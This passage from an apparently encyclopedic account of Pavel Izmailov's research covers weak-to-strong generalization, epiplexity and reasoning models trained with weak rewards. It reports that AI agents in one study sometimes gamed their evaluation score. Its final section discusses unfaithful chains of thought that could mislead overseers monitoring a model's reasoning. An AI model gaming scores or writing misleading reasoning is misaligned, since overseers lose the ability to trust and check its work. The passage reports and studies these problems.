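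The paper has twelve authors. Izmailov is one of ten marked as primary authors, along with Leopold Aschenbrenner, Bowen Baker, Collin Burns, Yining Chen, Adrien Ecoffet, Leo Gao, Manas Joglekar, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeff Wu. The other two, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, are the team's leaders. The paper describes the work as a joint team project, and Izmailov's individual part in it is not public.

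For each task, the team compared three training runs:

1. The weak teacher: train a small model on correct labels, then have it label a fresh set of examples, mistakes included.
2. The student: train the strong model on the weak teacher's labels.
3. The ceiling: train the same strong model on correct labels, to find out what it can do with good supervision.

The measure that connects them is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

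PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, then PGR is (75 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 15/20, or 75%. A student no better than its teacher scores zero. PGR depends heavily on the ceiling. With a ceiling of 95%, the same student would score only 15/35, or 43%.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modeling

Students almost always did better than their teachers, but the margin depended on the task. For the language tasks, the team converted 22 standard datasets on subjects such as ethics, common sense and science into yes-or-no questions. Even with very weak teachers, PGR was above 20%, and for the largest students it was often above 50%.

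In chess, the models had to find the best first move in a puzzle. PGR exceeded 40% when teacher and student were close in size but fell to almost zero with the weakest teachers. It also fell as the students got larger. Some strong models solved fewer puzzles after training under a much weaker teacher than they did without that training. PGR does not measure this drop because it compares the student with the teacher, not with its own performance before that training.

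The students did worst at reward modeling, the task closest to how companies align chatbots, usually recovering about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. A reward model predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. Burns and colleagues concluded that the standard method of learning from human feedback would probably scale poorly to superhuman models without further work.

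The best-known result of the paper comes from an addition to the training objective, the auxiliary confidence loss. It replaces the teacher's label with a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × teacher's label + α × student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1

Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it a high probability. Ordinary training would pull the student toward 0.3. With α at 0.75, the highest value the team used, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student's answer stays "yes". Early in training α is near zero, so the student first follows the teacher and relies on its own predictions only later.

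With the weakest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model then performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. When teacher and student were similar in size, the loss helped little or slightly hurt performance.

In chess, the best remedy was a chain in which the weak model taught a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still. This worked better than having the weak model teach the largest model directly, but it gave only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modeling. For reward models, the best remedy was to first train the student on the text of the conversations without preference labels, which added roughly 10 to 20 percentage points to PGR. No remedy worked in every setting, and the paper presents them as proofs of concept, not as methods ready for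 use.

Several findings resemble those in Izmailov's earlier work. Larger students copied their teacher's mistakes less than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to copy them, and Burns and colleagues compared this with the distillation results. They also found a parallel to last-layer retraining. A linear classifier trained with correct labels on the strong model's internal features was 72% accurate on average. When the team first trained the whole model on the weak labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%, compared with 82% for training the whole model on correct labels. Training on the weak labels had made the correct answers easier to extract from the features, but the classifier still needed correct labels. Weight averaging, the idea that had made Izmailov well known, brought no improvement.

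### Human errors and human answers

One objection to the analogy is that a small model's errors may be easier to correct than a person's. Because language models learn to predict human writing, they can predict what people will get wrong. A superhuman model trained on human labels might therefore learn to give the answer a human would give. GPT-4 had no comparable training in predicting small models, which may be why it avoided their errors.

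The paper raises this objection, and experiments in its appendix suggest it is serious. When the team flipped correct labels at random, students could far exceed the accuracy of the labels, because random errors have no pattern to learn. When the student's features allowed it to reproduce the teacher's errors exactly, it barely improved on the teacher. In the most extreme test, the team wrote the weak model's answer into every question. Average PGR fell to 0.2% with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with about 20% and 80% on the original tasks. Human supervisors probably fall somewhere between these cases, but the study cannot show where. The team suggested testing this with real people, for example by having third graders supervise a strong model.

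Another objection is that GPT-4's pretraining data very likely contained simple science questions like those in the test, and may have included people's answers to them. The weak labels may therefore only have prompted GPT-4 to do a task it had already encountered in training. Knowledge beyond the human level would not appear in human text in the same way, and might be harder to elicit.

In reply, the team ran an experiment in which the teacher was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 that got 56.6% of the ImageNet test pictures right. The student was a newer network that had learned from images without any labels. It reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, which gives a PGR of 41.5%. Weak supervision can therefore bring out knowledge that a model did not get from labeled examples. But people recognize these objects easily, so the experiment does not show whether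 weak supervision can bring out knowledge that people lack.

Burns and colleagues also noted that they had measured the accuracy of their reward models but had not trained a chatbot against them, even though reinforcement learning tends to exploit a reward model's errors. Their wider plan, to align one model well enough that it could take over alignment research, depended on untested assumptions, including that a freshly pretrained model would not already be deceiving its developers.

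### What later studies found

Theorists soon began to explain why a student can outperform its teacher. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) studies regression, where a model predicts a number, and proves that the student's error is at most the teacher's error minus the disagreement between the two. If the teacher's mean squared error is 0.20 and the mean squared difference between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels is 0.05, the student's error is at most 0.15.

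The reason is geometric. The teacher, the student and the truth can be treated as three points, with error measured as squared distance. Assume that the functions the student can represent form a convex set, meaning that the line segment between any two points in the set stays inside it, and that the set contains the truth. Training on the teacher's labels moves the student to the point in the set nearest the teacher. The lines from that point to the teacher and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider, so by Pythagoras the squared distance from teacher to truth is at least the sum of the squared distances from student to teacher and from student to truth. The student's error is therefore lower than the teacher's by at least the squared distance between them, so, as in distillation, the student benefits from not matching the teacher exactly.

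Real networks do not meet these conditions exactly, and disagreeing with the teacher does not help when the student is wrong. For classification, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived limits that come from the teacher's accuracy, from how well its stated confidence matches that accuracy, and from training the student too long on the teacher's labels. The last problem had already appeared in the 2023 experiments, where the accuracy of students much stronger than their teachers often rose and then fell before they had seen all the data once.

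Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, applied weak-to-strong training to the problem of spurious correlations, which Kirichenko and Izmailov had studied. In the paper's mathematical model, a student given enough examples always outperforms its teacher if unusual cases, such as waterbirds on land, are equally common in the data that trained the teacher and the data the teacher labels. If the proportions differ, the gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference and can vanish. Experiments on Waterbirds and other datasets supported this. Retraining the student on the examples where it was most confident improved the results without requiring group labels.

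*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) clarified the role of pretraining by testing hundreds of snapshots saved while two families of open language models, Pythia and OLMo, were being pretrained. Early snapshots did not surpass their weak teachers, but later ones did, and the transition was fairly sharp. This fits the 2023 view that weak labels bring out what a model has already learned. It does not resolve the objection about human answers, because pretraining supplies both general concepts and examples of people solving the task.

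Other groups have worked on closing the remaining gap. Burns and colleagues had tried keeping only the labels the teacher was most confident about, but this helped only when the labels were very poor. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses a small set of correctly labeled examples to train a separate network that predicts which of the teacher's labels are right, based on the teacher's internal activity. The student trains on the labels predicted to be right, and can then teach a larger student. To apply this to a superhuman model, people would have to supply correct labels for cases they can judge, and the network's predictions would have to remain accurate on cases they can't.

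AI agents achieved the highest score. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with half a billion weights to teach one with four billion which chatbot answers people prefer, a task similar to the one with the worst results in 2023. The five authors included Kirchner and Leike, who had worked on the original paper. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel on their own ideas, reached 0.97 in another five days for about $18,000.

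The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and they sometimes gamed the score, so tests on other tasks are better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study published in April, reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it produced no statistically significant improvement. They suspected that the cause was their simple way of reading out the model's preferences.

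Izmailov was not an author of that study, but his NYU group has carried the question of weak supervision over to reasoning models, in work by Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*

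## Reasoning models, NYU research and public views since 2024

The reasoning models in that study are language models trained to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Izmailov had worked on some of the first commercial reasoning models, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Much less is public about that work than about his academic papers, because the companies keep most of their methods secret.

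### OpenAI's o1 and the Claude models

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the September 2024 announcement of o1, large-scale reinforcement learning taught the model to use its chain of thought productively. During training, it got better at noticing its mistakes, splitting hard steps into easier ones, and trying another approach when the first one failed. Accuracy rose with more training and with more computing time per question. On a qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's score to 83%.

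OpenAI did not disclose the problems, scoring method or learning algorithm used to train o1. *o1 a technical primer*, an outside analysis on the Alignment Forum, suggests that o1 explores alternatives within its chain of thought rather than through a separate search procedure, but acknowledges that outsiders don't know exactly how it works.

Such training can work like the published method that Rahman and colleagues used, in which the model writes several attempts at a problem with a known answer. An automatic check gives each attempt one point for a right final answer and none for a wrong one. If two of eight attempts succeed, training reinforces everything in those two, including any steps that didn't help. If all eight succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the scores.

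OpenAI's credits for o1 list Izmailov under reasoning research as one of more than 90 "Contributors", ranked below 21 "foundational" and 47 "core" contributors. The same tier includes Timur Garipov, his co-author from 2018, and three of his co-authors on the weak-to-strong paper. Izmailov is not in the separate lists for safety work. He had left OpenAI months before the announcement, so the credit is for earlier work.

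Less is publicly known about Izmailov's work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4, both from 2025. He does not say on his website what he contributed to either. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes him as a member of Anthropic's original reasoning-model team, which suggests that he joined the effort early.

Long contributor lists show that Izmailov worked on o1, but they can't be used to trace any particular idea, experiment or piece of code in these models to him. The models are now several generations old.

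### Epiplexity: what a limited observer can learn

Izmailov's university papers describe their methods in full. The most ambitious of them, *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), proposes a way to measure how much a model can learn from a dataset. Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and Yiding Jiang share first authorship, and Izmailov is fourth of six authors.

The usual measure of information, Shannon entropy, is the average number of bits needed to record the outcome of a random process:

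*H*(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Measured by entropy, random static carries more information than a photograph of the same size, although there is nothing to learn from static.

Shannon entropy also does not account for how much computation is needed. AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. Its network holds megabytes of knowledge about chess, but by this measure it learned almost nothing, because the rules and the learning algorithm are short and running a fixed procedure cannot increase Shannon entropy.

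Finzi and colleagues therefore define information for an observer who can afford at most *T* steps of computation. They consider every program *P* that can, within that limit, generate samples of the data and calculate the probability of any given sample. Recording the data with such a program takes |*P*| bits for the program itself, plus an average of E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)] bits for whatever it fails to predict. The best program, *P*\*, has the smallest total:

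*P*\* = arg min { |*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)] }

The two parts of that total are the new measures:

- Epiplexity, *S*_T(*X*) = |*P*\*|, is the length of the best program. It measures the structure that the observer can find.
- Time-bounded entropy, *H*_T(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], measures what still looks random to that observer.

Suppose that only three programs can describe a certain data set:

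| Program | Computation needed | Length in bits | Unpredicted bits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface statistics | Little | 100 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Recurring patterns | Moderate | 400 | 500 | 900 |
| Exact rule | Very large | 60 | 10 | 70 |

An observer who has time to run only the first program finds 100 bits of structure. With more computing time, the observer can run the second program, and epiplexity rises to 400 bits. With enough time to run the exact rule, epiplexity falls to 60 bits. The Shannon entropy is at most 10 bits throughout, because it doesn't depend on the observer.

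In an extreme case, a secure random-number generator can stretch a secret 128-bit key into a million binary digits. Their Shannon entropy is at most 128 bits, since the key determines all of them. An observer without the key cannot feasibly tell them from coin tosses, so their time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and their epiplexity is close to zero.

### An example with cellular automata

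The paper illustrates the difference with cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each on or off. At every step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state from its current state and those of its two neighbors. The team filled a row of 64 cells at random, ran a rule for 48 steps, and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. They compared three rules:

- Rule 15 produces simple repeating patterns. The loss quickly fell to its minimum, so both epiplexity and time-bounded entropy were low.
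- Rule 30 produces apparent chaos. The models made no progress, which means maximal time-bounded entropy and no epiplexity.
- Rule 54 produces shapes that move and collide. The loss kept falling slowly as the models learned more of these patterns, and epiplexity was high.

Shannon entropy does not distinguish between the three rules. The first row determines the last one, so the entropy of the last row given the first is zero for all three.

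Nobody can search through all possible programs, so the researchers estimate epiplexity from the training of neural networks. The simpler of their two methods subtracts the final loss from the loss on each new example and adds up the differences. If the losses on four successive examples are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, and the final loss is 2, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. Noise scores zero because the loss never falls, and trivial data scores low because the loss falls at once.

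Izmailov also co-wrote the award-winning paper on the marginal likelihood, which had treated poor early predictions as a distraction when judging a trained model. The new estimate measures the gap between early and late predictions, because that gap indicates how much the model has learned.

Finzi and colleagues say that this estimate is not rigorous. Their second method trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and calculates how many bits are needed to reproduce the student. It is rigorous but usually 2 to 10 times slower. The first estimate is typically several times larger than the second, though the two correlate well across the paper's data sets.

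A further experiment with rule 54 resembles the move to the exact rule in the table above. One network predicted the last row directly, while another could work through the intermediate rows. The direct network did better until the computing budget passed a threshold. Then the step-by-step network suddenly did better and the estimated epiplexity dropped, probably because that network had learned to apply the simple rule itself. The team expects such drops to be rare with natural data, where more computation should usually reveal more structure.

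### Learning more than the data's source contains

The paper disputes the view that a model trained on human writing can at best match the people who wrote it, using an example from Ilya Sutskever. To predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story, a model has to work out who did it from the clues. The author chose the murderer in advance, so they didn't need to solve the case.

The team built a simple version of this situation. A program generated sequences of eight symbols from a table giving the chance that one symbol would follow another. The model saw the sequence and part of the table. To predict well, it had to use the visible rows and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far, which the generating program never did. The models learned both skills, and epiplexity was higher than when the whole table was visible or hidden. This refutes the general claim that a model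 can learn only what its data's source contains, although estimating a few frequencies is still far from surpassing human experts.

### Choosing training data

If epiplexity measures reusable structure, training on data with higher epiplexity should help models on new tasks. To test this, the researchers trained models on chess games written in two ways. One version gave the moves and then the final board, which the model could work out simply by tracking the moves. The other gave the final board first, so the model had to infer the moves that led to it. The board-first version had higher loss and higher epiplexity.

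After further training on new tasks, models from the two groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those that had seen the board first were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. A lower training loss therefore did not indicate the more useful data.

Internet text had the highest estimated epiplexity, followed by chess games and small images. More than 99% of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of pixels. These results fit the experience that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images. The team also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which automatically selecting training text had improved a language model, and found that the selected text had higher epiplexity.

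The evidence for practical use is suggestive but limited. One of the two chess tasks showed no benefit, and text differs from images in many ways besides epiplexity. Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee good performance on a particular task, because the structure a model learns may be irrelevant to it. The measured values also depend on the networks used to estimate them, so a low value may mean either that the data has little structure or that this kind of network did not learn it.

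Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the paper proves that epiplexity can grow without limit, but only logarithmically with the size of the data. Its estimates for natural data grow much faster, and no theorem yet explains why.

### When weak rewards are enough

The April 2026 paper by Rahman and colleagues is closer to Izmailov's work at OpenAI. He is the last of its six authors, a position usually given to the senior researcher. Salman Rahman of the University of California, Los Angeles, and Jingyan Shen of NYU are equal first authors. The researchers studied when reinforcement learning still improves reasoning with poor supervision, testing very few training problems, answer keys with errors, and rewards based on the model's own outputs instead of an answer key.

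The table shows the gains from training three small models on just eight math problems. Gains are in percentage points, measured when the training reward leveled off.

| Model | Step where reward leveled off | Gain on math test | Gain on science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 3.9 |

The Llama model reached a perfect training score fastest but generalized least to new problems. Rahman and colleagues concluded that it had memorized the answers. It needed at least 512 training problems to generalize meaningfully, while the Qwen models did nearly as well on math with eight problems as with 2,048. When at least half of the training answers were wrong, Llama did worse on new math problems, but its training reward hardly changed.

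Llama's outputs were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety could not explain this. The difference lay in what the paper calls reasoning faithfulness, the extent to which the written steps logically support the final answer. Llama often gave correct answers after steps that did not justify them.

The comparison between model families is weak evidence by itself, because Qwen and Llama differ in their training data and in many other ways. The length of the learning phase is also only a rough guide to how much a model improves, since the general Qwen model leveled off well before the math version but gained slightly more on the math test.

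A controlled experiment with a Llama base model is more convincing. After the team trained the model on worked solutions with explicit reasoning, reinforcement learning produced generalization under all three kinds of weak supervision. It did not do so when the initial training used the same problems with only the final solutions. Additional pretraining on mathematics strengthened the effect but could not replace the worked reasoning.

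Like the weak-to-strong experiments, these results suggest that poor supervision works best when the model already has much of the relevant ability. In one case, training a math-specialized Qwen model on eight graph puzzles raised its score on the math test by 21 points. Eight puzzles can hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so the training probably brought out skills it already had.

### Doubts about faithful chains of thought

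In AI safety, "faithful" usually has a stricter meaning, which is that a chain of thought shows how the model actually reached its answer. A model might guess an answer and then write a sound argument for it. The steps would support the answer, as Rahman and colleagues require, but they would misrepresent how the model reached it.

This matters because developers hope to supervise models by reading their reasoning. When OpenAI released o1, it said the chain of thought could let the company "read the mind" of the model and watch for signs of manipulation, if the chain was faithful and legible. OpenAI cited such monitoring as one reason for hiding the raw text from users, along with user experience and competitive advantage.

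In a Quanta Magazine article published on 31 July 2026, Izmailov doubted that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought. "Maybe it will," he said, but "the chances are not very high." The way rewards are usually assigned supports his doubt, because a check that looks only at the final answer gives an honest account and a misleading one the same score.

Experiments have found unfaithful reasoning in practice. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. The models sometimes gave plausible arguments for contradictory answers, although nothing in the questions pushed them toward one answer. Quanta Magazine describes a 2025 study of open reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the written steps had minimal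 effect on the answers to math questions. In a 2024 experiment at NYU, strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who views reasoning models more favorably, told the magazine that OpenAI's model reasons "like a human would". Apple researchers had earlier found that reasoning models failed on surprisingly simple problems, but Bubeck said this reflected a quirk of models that are now obsolete. The researchers interviewed for the article agreed that failures of small open models may not carry over to the newest systems, so current models may not be as unfaithful as the older ones in these studies. But Bubeck's examples concern whether the models solve problems, and a model can solve a problem without accurately reporting how it did so.

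Rewarding faithful reasoning directly would be difficult, because a judge would need an independent way to know how the model reached its answer. Without one, training could teach the model to write reasoning that the judge rates highly. In 2024, OpenAI gave a related reason for not training o1's chain of thought to follow its policies or please users. It said monitoring works only if the model can express its thoughts in unaltered form.
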